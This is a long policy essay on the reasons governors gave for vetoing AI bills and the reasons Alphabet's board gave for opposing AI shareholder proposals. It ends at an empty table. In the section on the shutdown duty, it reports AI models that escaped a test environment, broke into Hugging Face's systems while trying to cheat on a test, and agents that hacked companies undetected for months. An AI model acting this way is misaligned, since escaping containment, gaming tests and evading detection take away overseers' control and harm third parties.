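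In a one-page message, *Governor's Veto* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2025), Youngkin argued that existing law already protects consumers, that the bill would burden businesses, especially small ones, and that Virginia would lose jobs and investment. These reasons would justify a veto if they were all true and the losses were large. In that respect his argument is more direct than Newsom's, but he gave readers much less to check.

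Youngkin listed areas of law, "discriminatory practices, privacy, data use, libel, and more", but didn't name a statute. Some of these laws surely apply to AI, since an employer who discriminates doesn't escape liability by using software. But a rejected applicant who doesn't know that software made the decision, or how, may never sue. HB 2094 was meant to make developers and users look for discrimination in advance. To show that existing law was enough, Youngkin needed to identify a law that imposes a similar duty or explain why the threat of lawsuits would have the same effect.

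Youngkin called the bill a "rigid framework" without citing a provision, but it was more flexible than that phrase suggests. *Virginia Gov. Youngkin signs one AI bill, vetoes another* notes that it included a discretionary right to cure (a chance for a company to correct a violation) and required the attorney general to issue an investigative demand before taking enforcement action. Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting "algorithmic discrimination"* (2025) reports that the bill was considered friendlier to business than Colorado's law. Youngkin's point about small firms is more plausible, because a company with five employees may need much the same paperwork as one with 500.

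All of Youngkin's figures describe past growth. His administration had met its goal of helping to launch 10,000 startups, and he also claimed "thousands of tech jobs" and hundreds of millions of dollars in growth. He gave no source for these figures, and none measures what the bill would have cost. National Law Review's *Virginia's Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025) puts a figure of nearly $30 million in compliance costs next to its summary of his reasons, so a reader could easily take it for his, but it does not appear in his message. A month before the veto, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a business lobby that opposed the bill, had complained that nobody had properly analysed its effect on smaller businesses, and Youngkin's message contains no such analysis.

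Youngkin, unlike Newsom, could have proposed changes to the bill. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Governor's Amendments and Vetoes* (2025) records that he vetoed 157 bills that session and returned 160 with amendments. One of the amended bills restricted the use of AI in criminal justice. Another would have created rules for organisations run through blockchain software, which Youngkin proposed replacing with a study. He could have proposed a study for HB 2094 as well, or an exemption for small firms. The bill was not due to take effect until July 2026, according to the legislative tracking service Plural Policy (2025), so there was time. He may have seen no point in amending the bill because he rejected its whole framework, but in that case the burden on small firms was not the deciding reason for his veto.

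### Familiar patterns of argument

Both governors endorsed the goal before rejecting the bill. Newsom called SB 1047 "well-intentioned", and Youngkin wrote that he supports "responsible governance" of AI. Hirschman (1988), in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, described this as a typical move by opponents of reform, who endorse a popular goal, "sincerely or otherwise", and then attack the means. He sorted their arguments into three types:

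- Perversity: the reform will produce the opposite of what its supporters want.
- Futility: the reform will change nothing that matters.
- Jeopardy: the reform will endanger something valuable that people have already achieved.

A more recent classification, *Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020), lists 12 arguments used by people who accept that the climate is changing but resist strong action. The arguments fall into four groups: making someone else responsible, promoting weak solutions, emphasising the downsides of action, and giving up. Lamb and colleagues began with their own expert judgement and refined the list using testimony to the Massachusetts legislature and media coverage from several countries.

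Most of what the two governors wrote fits one scheme or the other, although some of the matches are loose.

| Claim | Hirschman | Lamb and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Newsom: the public will feel falsely secure | Perversity | No close match |
| Newsom: dangerous small models will escape the law | Futility, in part | No close match |
| Newsom: the bill may curtail innovation | Jeopardy | Emphasising the downsides |
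| Newsom: the state needs better evidence and must "get this right" | No close match | "Policy perfectionism", or excessive caution |
| Youngkin: existing laws protect consumers | Futility, loosely | "All talk, little action", or pointing to past progress |
| Youngkin: the bill would undo Virginia's growth | Jeopardy | Emphasising the downsides |
| Youngkin: government should enable innovators | No close match | "No sticks, just carrots" |

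These matches should not count as evidence against the governors, because anyone who sincerely and correctly believes that a measure will fail, backfire or cost too much will use one of Hirschman's patterns. In the inequality p × r × L > C, a futility argument is a claim that r, the share of the risk removed, is zero. A perversity argument is a claim that r is negative, and a jeopardy argument is a claim that the cost C includes the loss of something valuable. Neither scheme provides a likelihood ratio for any of its patterns.

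Hirschman accepted that perverse effects "do show up here and there" but doubted that they are as common as opponents of reform claim. In his example, which closely resembles Newsom's "false sense of security", compulsory seat belts may make some drivers less careful and so cause some accidents, but they are unlikely to increase total deaths. He also studied a Colombian land reform of 1936 that local accounts dismissed as wholly perverse, and found that it had done a good deal of good. He thought perverse effects should be rare partly because governments repeat similar policies and correct their mistakes. This reason is weaker for a law like SB 1047, because legislators had few precedents to learn from.

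People who want more reform use some of the same arguments. Hirschman noted that progressives out of power use the perversity and futility arguments too. Stern (2020), in *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay*, pointed out that campaigners can delay progress by insisting on transformational change and rejecting smaller steps. Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 covered too little resembles that mistake, which people make in good faith.

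Lamb and colleagues acknowledged that the arguments on their list often contain partial truths and that people may offer them sincerely. A follow-up paper, *Intent in climate delay discourses* (Lamb and Mattila, 2025), suggests judging intent mainly from a speaker's interests, behaviour and track record, which a reader can't get from one message. It also proposes two signs that a reader can find in a text: many objections in quick succession, and vagueness about whether the writer wants any action at all. Youngkin's message shows both signs more strongly than Newsom's. Youngkin fitted at least six objections into a few short paragraphs and mentioned no future protection for consumers, whereas Newsom committed himself to further legislation. But veto messages are short and usually list the governor's objections, so the first sign means less here than it would in a debate.

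### Checks that need only the text

With the refusal and the proposed measure side by side, a reader can make the following checks:

1. Find the provision behind each objection and see whether the author has described it correctly.
2. Ask whether the objection, if true, supports rejecting the measure, narrowing it or making it stricter.
3. Look for anything in the measure that already deals with the objection, such as an exemption, a review date or a power to update a threshold.
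4. Ask what each figure measures, and whether it is an effect of the measure.
5. Ask whether each alternative would do the same job, and whether the decision-maker could have had both.
6. Write down every concession and promise that is specific enough to compare with what the author does next.

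## What California's governor did after his vetoes

Legislators can test whether a governor meant an objection by sending him a new bill without the provision he objected to. Outsiders can apply this *repair test* by comparing his stated objection with the new bill's text and seeing whether he signs it. A signature is some evidence that the objection was sincere, and a second veto is some evidence that it wasn't. If legislators instead keep the criticised provision, change something else and get his signature, the provision was probably not enough to cause the first veto by itself, and the other change may have mattered more than he admitted.

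A clean test of a veto's stated reason would change one provision and return the bill to the governor within a week. In practice a year goes by, legislators rewrite several provisions at once, and a scandal or an election can change what the governor wants. Some objections are also hard for legislators to address. In the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), a compilation of that autumn's messages, Gavin Newsom repeated one paragraph about budget pressures, word for word, for bills on subjects as different as hydrogen fuel and school meals. Legislators could do little about that objection except find the money. His objections to AI bills were mostly about what the bills required, which legislators can change.

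Newsom later signed laws on the same subjects as three AI bills he had vetoed: SB 1047 covered the largest models, SB 7 covered automated firing and discipline, and AB 1064 covered children's use of companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner.

| Bills | Stated objection | Change in the later text | Objection met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024), then SB 53 (2025) | Covers only the largest and most expensive models | Same 10^26 threshold; no cost floor; main duties only for companies with high revenue | No |
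| SB 1047, then SB 53 | Ignores how people use a model, and sets strict standards for basic functions | Still ignores the use, but asks mostly for disclosure | In part |
| SB 1047, then SB 53 | Lacks an empirical analysis | An expert report came first | Yes |
| SB 7 (2025), then SB 947 (2026) | Requires notices about even innocuous tools | Notice only after a system has been the main basis for discipline or dismissal | Yes |
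| SB 7, then SB 947 | Bans customer ratings as the main input | No such ban | Yes |
| SB 7, then SB 947 | Comes before anyone has assessed new privacy regulations | Fits around the regulations but doesn't wait for them | No |
| AB 1064 (2025), then the child-safety laws of September 2026 | Could amount to a ban on minors' use of chatbots | Depends on the standard the new laws set for chatbots | The signing alone doesn't show it |

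### SB 53 and the threshold he had criticised

Newsom had criticized SB 1047 for resting on no empirical analysis. Experts he convened published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June 2025, drawing on empirical research, historical analysis and simulations. That September he signed SB 53, by Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047. Since he signed a bill so soon after the report, he probably had not asked for evidence just to avoid legislating.

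Newsom did much worse on coverage. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations, the same number as in SB 1047. Legislators removed the $100 million cost floor, so falling computing prices no longer reduce the law's coverage, but they added a test of company size. The main duties apply to "large" developers, which the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) describes as generally companies with substantial annual revenue, and the statute sets the threshold at $500 million. Like SB 1047, SB 53 does not cover a small firm that cheaply trains a specialised model for dangerous biology, so Newsom's warning about a "false sense of security" applies at least as well to the law he signed.

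The law is also harder to update than the governor had seemed to want when he asked for regulation that keeps pace with the technology. A July 2025 draft would have let the attorney general change the definition of a large developer by regulation (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Under the final version, a state department recommends changes to the definitions each year, but only the Legislature can make them.

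In SB 53, legislators dropped most of what SB 1047 would have compelled developers to do. The bill still requires a large developer to write, publish and follow its own framework for high-risk situations, according to a summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Developers must report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to the committee's September 2025 analysis. SB 1047 would have allowed 72 hours. SB 53 doesn't forbid the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and it doesn't require a developer to be able to shut a model down or to hire an outside auditor. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far lower than under SB 1047. Newsom had not objected to the audits, the shutdown duty or the penalties in his veto message.

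Legislators kept the provision he had criticised most clearly, removed several he had not mentioned, and got his signature. Suppose, with invented figures, that a governor who vetoed SB 1047 mainly because of its threshold would have had a 20% chance of signing a second bill with the same threshold and a much lighter burden on developers. If the burden had been his main reason, the chance would have been 70%. The signature then has a likelihood ratio of 20/70, or about 0.29, and a reader who began with even odds between the two reasons should put the chance that the threshold was the main one at about 22%.

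Newsom's defenders can reply that a flaw he could tolerate in a cheap law may be intolerable in an expensive one. If SB 1047 would have prevented $15 million of expected harm at a cost of $20 million, and SB 53 prevents $5 million at a cost of $1 million (again, invented figures), a consistent governor would veto the first and sign the second without changing his mind about thresholds. This is a decent argument, but it depends on cost, and Newsom's message contained no cost estimate. It also doesn't answer the complaint about false security, because people who believe that the state is supervising AI companies are more mistaken if the companies only have to publish and follow rules they wrote themselves.

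On balance, SB 53 supports Zvi Mowshowitz's suspicion, at the time of the veto, that Newsom was worried about the effect on industry. Newsom may instead have learned from his experts that size is the best available way to choose which developers to regulate, but he could have said so. When he looked back on SB 53 in a 2026 executive order, he wrote that it built on the experts' recommendations, but he didn't mention thresholds.

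### The shutdown duty comes back

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models left a test environment without human direction and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to *Newsom signs executive order to consider AI regulation* (Wright, 2026).

The incident counts against one of Newsom's objections to SB 1047. He had wanted the law to consider whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", but nobody had deployed these models. A law that applied only to deployment in hospitals, banks or power stations would not have covered a laboratory test. SB 1047's duties started before training, though they might not have prevented the intrusion, because they dealt more with protecting models from intruders than with containing the models themselves.

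The incident tells us little about his worry over small models, because it happened at one of the largest developers.

On September 18 Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). He cited attempts to make bioweapons with AI products and agents that had hacked other companies, in some instances "undetected for months". The order placed no new duty on developers. It gave a state agency until November 16 to advise on the feasibility and likely effect of at least four changes to state law:

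- placing independent verification organisations inside large frontier developers to carry out periodic audits and evaluations
- having safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments independently verified
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with outsiders checking that it keeps working
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to include a range of cases in which developers lose control of a model

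Kuang (2026) pointed out in *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules* that some of these ideas came from the bill Newsom had vetoed. Newsom also repeated his veto message's count of 32 leading AI companies in California, but this time he added that economic growth is "fully compatible with common sense regulations".

The agency's recommendations came out on November 18. They go further than SB 1047 in several respects (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026; CalMatters in the Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, 2026).

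| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 calculations and $100 million | Models above 10^26 calculations, with the main duties for large companies | Baseline standards for all AI developers, with further duties for large ones |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down copies they control | No duty | Developers of large systems must demonstrate the ability, and the state may order a shutdown in an emergency |
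| Outside checks | Yearly audit from 2026 | None required | Independent testing during training, development and deployment |
| Critical incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | Report within 48 hours |

The state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI, and developers would have to disclose how much computing power they devote to automating their own research. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees.

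Of everything in the record, the baseline standards come closest to addressing Newsom's 2024 complaint about small models. But his order asked only about frontier developers and frontier models, so the wider coverage seems to have come from the agency and its four expert advisers. The standards may also turn out to be modest, since the term "baseline standards" could mean either a one-page form or full safety testing for a company with five employees.

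A kill switch helps only after someone notices a problem. If agents can go undetected for months, the recommendations on testing and reporting may do more good than the kill switch, which made headlines. Testing depends on honest auditors, but Rif Saurous, who works at the auditing nonprofit METR, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. To address this, the recommendations suggest that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, so that developers don't choose their own, as they would have under SB 1047.

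No law had followed by early December 2026. Legislators were due back on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority. Newsom has therefore praised a set of proposals without having to sign or veto them. Under the repair test, his praise counts for much less than a signature, because he can support the general idea while avoiding the arguments over wording that led to his earlier vetoes.

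### Automated firing and discipline

With SB 7, the repair matched the objections much better. Senator Jerry McNerney's bill would have regulated employers' use of automated decision systems, software that produces scores, rankings or recommendations about workers. When Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, he agreed that unregulated use of these systems could hurt workers. But he objected that the bill required employers to give notice of "even the most innocuous tools" and stopped them using customer ratings as the main input, which he said could be a useful way to reward good employees. He also said the state's privacy agency was about to issue regulations that partly covered the same ground, and that legislators should see how well those worked before passing a new law.

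These objections are useful because Newsom identified provisions on notices and ratings that McNerney could delete, and wrote that legislation should address specific unfair uses of customer reviews instead of banning their use.

McNerney then introduced SB 947. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis from June, calls the bill significantly narrower than SB 7 and notes that it dropped the requirements for employers to give notice before using a system and to tell job applicants about one, as well as the ban on customer ratings. Newsom signed the bill on September 30, 2026.

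GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the final text, which takes effect in July 2027. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the system's output is the main basis for the decision, a human must corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the output or other relevant information, which may include customer reviews. If the human can't corroborate the output, the employer can't use it. The employer must give the employee a written notice with the decision, and the employee can ask for a description of the data behind it. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. McNerney kept the central protection of SB 7, the rule against leaving such decisions entirely to software, and addressed nearly all of the governor's complaints about notices and ratings.

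SB 947 did not meet Newsom's objection that the state should wait to see how the new privacy regulations worked. They were still "forthcoming" in October 2025, so by September 2026 nobody could have had even a full year of evidence about them. The bill leaves businesses subject to the regulations and spares employers from some duplicate notices under other laws. These provisions coordinate the bill with other rules but do not assess the regulations. The committee's June analysis quotes Newsom's paragraphs on notices and ratings but omits his paragraph on the regulations, perhaps because its staff guessed, correctly, that he would not insist on waiting. "Wait and see" is an easy reason to add to a message that already has better ones, and it does not seem to have been decisive here.

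Between June and September, legislators removed more than Newsom had asked them to. The June version protected independent contractors and covered "deactivation", when a platform cuts off a worker's account. The final version protects employees and doesn't mention contractors, and its main duties no longer extend to deactivation. It also calls for corroboration where the June version required an independent investigation. Uber and Lyft, which depend on contractors, were among the opponents in June. Newsom's message had not criticised the coverage of contractors, so outsiders can't tell whether he would have signed a bill that fixed only what he had criticised.

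Even so, SB 947 is the best evidence of sincerity in the three cases. A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill in June, arguing that it regulated low-risk uses and undid some of the amendments made to SB 7. If Newsom had vetoed SB 7 merely to please employers, he would have had plenty of reason to veto SB 947 too. But the later cuts may have softened some of that opposition, and the powerful California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill.

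### Children's companion chatbots

AB 1064 would have banned companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*). Newsom objected that restrictions this broad might unintentionally lead to a total ban on minors' use of these products.

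Newsom's objection that the bill could amount to a ban is at least plausible. A chatbot built on a general language model can produce almost any kind of text if a user tries hard enough, and every developer can now foresee that. A company whose chatbot failed once in a million conversations might have had to exclude everyone under 18. Supporters could answer that a product that sometimes encourages a child to self-harm should stay off the market until it no longer does, but that is an argument for accepting a ban, not evidence that the bill wouldn't impose one. Requiring reasonable precautions, or setting a maximum failure rate in a standard test, would have avoided the problem.

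He didn't propose either. Axios reported in *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) that it was unclear what changes would satisfy him and that his office did not respond when asked. But he promised to develop a bill the following year that would build on SB 243, a milder law he signed on the day of the veto. According to his message, which the California Legislature reproduced, SB 243 requires companies to tell minors they are talking to an AI, remind them to take breaks and prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for them.

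Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025), a statement from the bill's sponsor, blamed the veto on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". Industry groups did campaign for a veto, and the Los Angeles Times' *State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit* (2025) describes social media advertisements in which groups such as TechNet urged the public to ask for one. But this pressure doesn't show that the governor was wrong about the bill's text, because lobbyists sometimes find real drafting problems.

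On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed 13 bills on protecting children from technology, and California's new laws that month included restrictions on chatbots. He kept his promise to return to the subject, which is mild evidence that he had not raised his objection just to get rid of it. Whether legislators fixed the defect he objected to depends on what the new laws require, not on how many bills he signed. If the laws require precautions that a careful company can take, they address his objection. If they bar minors from any chatbot that could foreseeably misbehave, Newsom accepted in 2026 what he had called a possible ban in 2025, and his objection looks much weaker.

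### Explaining the turn of 2026

In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill that included a shutdown duty, and two years later he asked his agencies how to create one. He may have learned something from the Hugging Face incident, or he may have been responding to a frightened public, to lobbyists or to his hopes of becoming president. Several of these could be true at once.

If new facts changed Newsom's mind, we would expect him to have acted after the incident, with measures that fit it, and to have left his policies on unrelated subjects unchanged. The measures do fit, since he asked for a definition of reportable incidents that would cover "recently reported incidents" and for a switch to stop runaway models. The timing fits a little less well. He signed the order about eight weeks after CNN first covered the intrusion, and the Legislature was still passing bills on August 31, so he could have asked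 for amendments before the session ended. But more incidents were coming to light, and the first may not have persuaded him. New facts about runaway models can't explain SB 947, because it had already passed the Senate by 29 votes to 9 and reached its second Assembly committee before July.

Public alarm fits the timing better. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that AI could "kill all humans", several industry leaders backed a call for a slowdown, and the order followed within days. Kuang attributes Newsom's change of mind to growing public alarm. But the incidents caused much of that alarm, so under either explanation Newsom would have changed his mind in the same few weeks. Separating the two would require a scare that contained no new information, or an important finding that hardly anyone heard about. The distinction also matters less than it might seem, because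 a governor who acts because voters are afraid of a real danger may still be adopting a sound measure.

The lobbying explanation fits 2024 and 2025 well, when Newsom vetoed bills that technology companies had fought. It can also explain the order, because by September 2026 some of those companies' leaders were asking for stricter rules. SB 947 is harder to explain this way, because the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Uber and Lyft all opposed it in June. The unions may have lobbied harder, but without an independent measure of which lobby was stronger, the claim that Newsom does what the stronger lobby wants would fit any decision.

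Ambition is a possible motive, since Newsom is widely expected to run for president and much of what he did in November suits a national campaign. He presented the recommendations in Washington, accused President Trump of leaving AI companies to police themselves, and called on Congress to adopt California's framework, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The order's deadlines for setting up the auditing system fall in May and December 2027, after he has left office, so someone else will have to deal with the difficulties. But a Democratic governor with no presidential plans might also criticise Trump, and new agencies take time to build. Mowshowitz had suggested ambition as a possible motive for the 2024 veto as well. If ambition explains both the veto and the reversal, then what helps a candidate must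 have changed, most likely because voters had become more worried about AI, which would make ambition and public alarm largely the same explanation.

These accounts are easiest to tell apart when they imply different choices on a specific decision. SB 947 is evidence against the view that Newsom simply follows the technology industry, and SB 53 is evidence against taking his complaint about thresholds at face value. The order and the recommendations do little to distinguish the accounts, because a governor who was convinced, alarmed, lobbied or campaigning could have issued both at almost no risk to himself.

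A special session would have revealed more about Newsom's sincerity, because it could have put a bill with a kill switch on his desk before January, leaving him to sign it or explain another veto. He raised the idea in September, and in late November AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, was still urging him to call one or use the powers he already had. A governor who wanted only publicity would have been happy to leave the bill to Becerra, but a sincere one with seven weeks left in office might have been too, so the absence of a session is weak evidence on its own.

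## Company boards' reasons for opposing shareholder proposals

Shareholders of the largest AI companies submit similar proposals to them almost every spring, and the boards publish a reply to each one that reaches the ballot.

### How a proposal reaches the ballot

An investor who has held at least $25,000 of a company's shares for a year, or at least $2,000 for three years, can submit a proposal for the annual meeting. The company prints it in the proxy statement, which describes the matters up for a vote, followed by the board's statement opposing it. Most shareholders vote before the meeting. The result is usually advisory, so the board can ignore a proposal even if a majority votes for it.

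The SEC bans materially false or misleading statements in a board's reasons, but the ban is a weak check on most of them. For example, "This report would not benefit shareholders" is an opinion, and under a 1991 Supreme Court ruling, a plaintiff could not win just by proving that the directors did not believe it. A claim that directors regularly discuss AI is easier to prove false, but doing so usually requires the minutes of board meetings.

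A company can leave a proposal out of its proxy statement on certain grounds, for instance that it concerns ordinary business or that the company has already done most of what it asks. Companies used to ask the SEC's staff to confirm that it would not object to an exclusion. In November 2025 the staff announced that it would stop reviewing nearly all of these requests for the coming proxy season, though companies still had to give notice when they excluded a proposal.

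Amazon's ballot changed the most. In 2025 it tried to exclude 12 proposals, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on voting. SEC staff agreed with Amazon on five, investors withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote, whereas two or three would have gone to a vote at the 2025 rate. The seven included proposals on AI, according to Minerva Analytics' *Amazon Shareholder Proposals*. Alphabet filed one exclusion notice in each year, and Meta filed two in 2025 and none in 2026.

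When a board keeps a proposal off the ballot, outsiders also lose evidence, because the board has to give legal grounds but doesn't have to argue that the idea is bad. Some investors campaigned against re-electing Amazon director Jonathan Rubinstein because he sat on the committee they held responsible for keeping proposals off the ballot (PRI's *Amazon Vote No on Directors (Jonathan Rubinstein)* (2026)). Shareholders still elected all 11 nominees, including Rubinstein.

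### What investors asked and how boards replied

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, by Glass Lewis' count, while the number of proposals rose into double figures. The proposals' subjects also changed, so the averages are an imperfect measure of investors' attitudes. At Alphabet in 2024, support was 17.6% for a report on AI misinformation, 18.5% for an assessment of AI-driven advertising and 7.4% for a proposal on board oversight of AI, based on vote totals in the company's *Form 8-K* (2024). By 2026 the proposals included one for a report on water use, which got 1.5% at Alphabet.

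The AI proposal with the most support in 2026 was a request that Amazon explain how it would meet its climate targets while building data centres. It received 18.4% of the vote. Similar proposals received 7.4% at Alphabet and 6.9% at Meta. A request for a report on the data used to train AI received 10.2% at Meta and, for the second year running, about 12% at Alphabet.

A proposal that Amazon form an AI advisory council, made up mainly of hourly warehouse and frontline workers, received 0.001% support. That figure is almost no evidence of what shareholders thought of the proposal, because those who voted in advance probably never had the chance to support it. United for Respect (2026) labelled it a floor resolution, meaning that its supporters presented it at the meeting itself. Consistent with this, Amazon (2026) listed four shareholder proposals in its proxy statement, whereas Quartr's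 *Amazon (AMZN) AGM 2026 summary* (2026) counts five at the meeting. Glass Lewis nevertheless cites the result as a sign that investors are reluctant to override boards.

Boards tend to give the same few reasons for opposing these proposals. Amazon's board cited strong governance and sustainability practices, according to Quartr. In Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), the board argued that a report on data privacy would be "duplicative", that existing policies and disclosures made an outside assessment of misinformation unnecessary, and that directors already oversaw AI. Each is a futility argument, since a measure that repeats what a company already does can't reduce risk further. Outsiders can test the claim by comparing what the proposal requests with the company's existing practices and disclosures.

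Alphabet's reply on misinformation does poorly on this test. Investors had asked for a third party to assess what additional steps the company could take. The board responded by listing current steps, including more than 350 exercises in which staff tried to make its models misbehave, a watermarking tool and reports filed under European rules. Such a list doesn't duplicate outside advice on what is missing. The board also named three independent evaluators it works with, but did not say that any of them had studied misinformation.

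On training data, the board described an internal system that tracks the origins of the data behind all of the company's AI models and applications. The system is reassuring if it works, but shareholders can't inspect it, and they had asked for a published account of the risks and of how well the company's precautions work. The system would also make that report easier to write. A better reason to refuse might be that an annual list of possible misuses of data would help people suing the company over copyright. The board did not give that reason, and the proposal would have let the company omit legally privileged information.

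### Alphabet's charter and the claim that oversight already exists

SHARE, a Canadian organisation that works with institutional investors, filed Proposal 12 on Alphabet's 2026 ballot for the United Church of Canada's pension plan. Under the proposal, the board would amend the charter that sets out its Audit Committee's duties so that the committee formally oversees the responsible development and use of AI, including risks to human rights. The committee would review Alphabet's AI strategy, the regulatory risks and how the company carried out its own AI policies, and it would discuss significant matters with the full board.

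Investors had made nearly the same request in 2024. The board replied that naming AI was unnecessary because the subject was "already subsumed" in the charter's broad categories (Alphabet (2024)). Those categories included civil and human rights, according to a passage quoted in Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Establish a Risk Oversight Committee* (2023). In October 2025, 16 months after shareholders rejected the request, the board split the committee's work between two committees and rewrote the list of categories.

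| | 2024 | Charters since October 2025 | Board's reply in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who oversees AI | Full board and Audit Committee, according to the board; charter does not name AI | Neither charter names AI | Full board, with help from three committees |
| Who oversees human rights | Audit Committee, by charter | Neither charter names human rights | Full board, for risks associated with AI |

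The board made five arguments in 2026. First, the full board is responsible for AI risks, including those to human rights, and discusses AI "regularly and extensively", so every director is accountable. Second, three committees help. The new Risk and Compliance Committee covers legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, including AI risks "as needed", the Audit Committee covers finance and infrastructure, and the Compensation Committee covers AI talent. Third, these broad categories let the committees adapt as risks change. Fourth, managers include AI in the company's general risk management system, and specialists in privacy, security and human rights work with the AI governance teams. Fifth, the directors have unusual technical expertise, and the company publishes AI principles, yearly progress reports and technical documents about its models.

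SHARE's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026), a letter urging shareholders to support the proposal, argued that the board's statement in opposition clarified for the first time since the restructuring who oversees AI. That is largely right. The board had described the full board's role in 2024, and the new information was which committees had taken over after October 2025. This information also appeared in part in a letter at the front of the same proxy statement, where the board's chair linked the new committee to the arrival of generative AI. But the proxy statement's table of who oversees which risks does not mention AI. The investors who filed the proposal could not have learned from the charters which committees oversee AI, so their request did not duplicate existing disclosure when they made it.

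Once the board had replied, investors had most of the information, but the directors still had no duty to continue the practices they described. A proxy statement describes what directors do now, and they can stop doing it without amending anything. This matters because, in 2024 and 2025, the board told investors to rely on the charter's categories and then deleted the one most relevant to their concern. In 2026 it repeated its argument that broad categories keep committees "nimble and flexible", although the categories had changed.

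Two other parts of the board's reply fit poorly with the proposal and the new committee's charter. The board contrasted oversight by all the directors with oversight by "just a single committee", but the proposal would have had the committee bring important matters to the full board. And under the charter, published as Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee*, the new committee is not responsible for risks that the board oversees directly. If the full board directly oversees AI, as the board emphasises in its reply, the charter seems to leave AI outside the committee's duties unless the directors decide otherwise. They may well have done so, but an outsider can't tell.

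The board also presented the new committee as part of a structure designed to give AI risks expert attention. It did not mention there that Alphabet had promised to create the committee in order to settle a lawsuit. Shareholders had sued over the company's alleged breaches of antitrust law, and Alphabet agreed to spend $500 million on compliance and to move risk oversight out of the audit committee, as described by Kohler, in *Alphabet Is Rethinking Board Risk Oversight*. The omission doesn't make the board's sentence false, but a reader could easily come away thinking that concern about AI had produced the committee. (The proposal didn't produce it either, as *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by the data company sec-api.io, suggests. Its text mentions the October changes, so investors wrote it afterwards.)

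The board's best argument, which it didn't make, is that naming a risk in a charter evidently doesn't ensure that directors control it. The old charter listed competition among the risks the committee oversaw, and Alphabet still ended up in the antitrust cases that led to the lawsuit. The same three directors sit on the Audit Committee and the Risk and Compliance Committee, so it may make little difference which committee's charter names a given risk.

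Amending a charter takes little effort, so even a small benefit could justify it. SHARE cites a Glass Lewis finding that 63% of the 100 largest American companies in a leading index had assigned AI to a specific committee, which suggests that doing so is not much of a burden. The board also did not address the argument that a committee would be more independent than the full board. The full board includes Alphabet's chief executive and its two founders, none of whom counts as independent, while every member of the two risk committees does.

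Directors probably do already oversee AI, as the board claimed, but it was wrong to say that the proposal would add nothing, because it would have added a written duty. As for sincerity, the board did say that it disliked "prescriptive" changes, and a wish to keep its discretion would explain both replies and the shorter charters. Directors who had just been through a lawsuit over their oversight might also have been wary of a new duty that plaintiffs could cite, but there is no direct evidence of that. The board reported how often each committee met but not how many meetings covered AI. Leaving out a fact that is easy to check can be informative, but this omission is only a mild reason for doubt because boards don't usually publish their agendas.

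### Correcting the votes for founder control

On June 5, 2026, Alphabet's shareholders gave 3.73% support to the charter proposal (461 million votes), 9.26% to the misinformation assessment (1,146 million) and 12.21% to the data-use report (1,511 million), out of 12,370 million votes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* tabulates these counts from the company's June 11 filing. Some sources give slightly higher percentages because they leave out abstentions, which Alphabet counts as votes against.

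These figures understate support among ordinary investors. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders, own most of a class of shares that carries ten votes each. If they hold a fraction f of the votes and oppose a proposal, then

support among everyone else = overall support / (1 − f)

According to the proxy statement, Page holds 27.4% of the voting power and Brin holds 25.3%, so their combined share, f, is 0.527. Support for the data-use report among everyone else was therefore 12.21% / 0.473, or about 26%.

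That figure is still too low because the founders' 52.7% is a share of all existing votes, while the 12.21% is a share of the votes counted. The count excluded about 1.2 billion votes whose holders did not take part and another 0.6 billion held by brokers without instructions from their clients. The founders' 7.48 billion votes were therefore 60.5% of those counted, so support among the other votes counted was 12.21 / 0.395, or about 31%.

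| Alphabet proposal, 2026 | All votes counted | Without founders, simple correction | Without founders, allowing for turnout | Without any ten-vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
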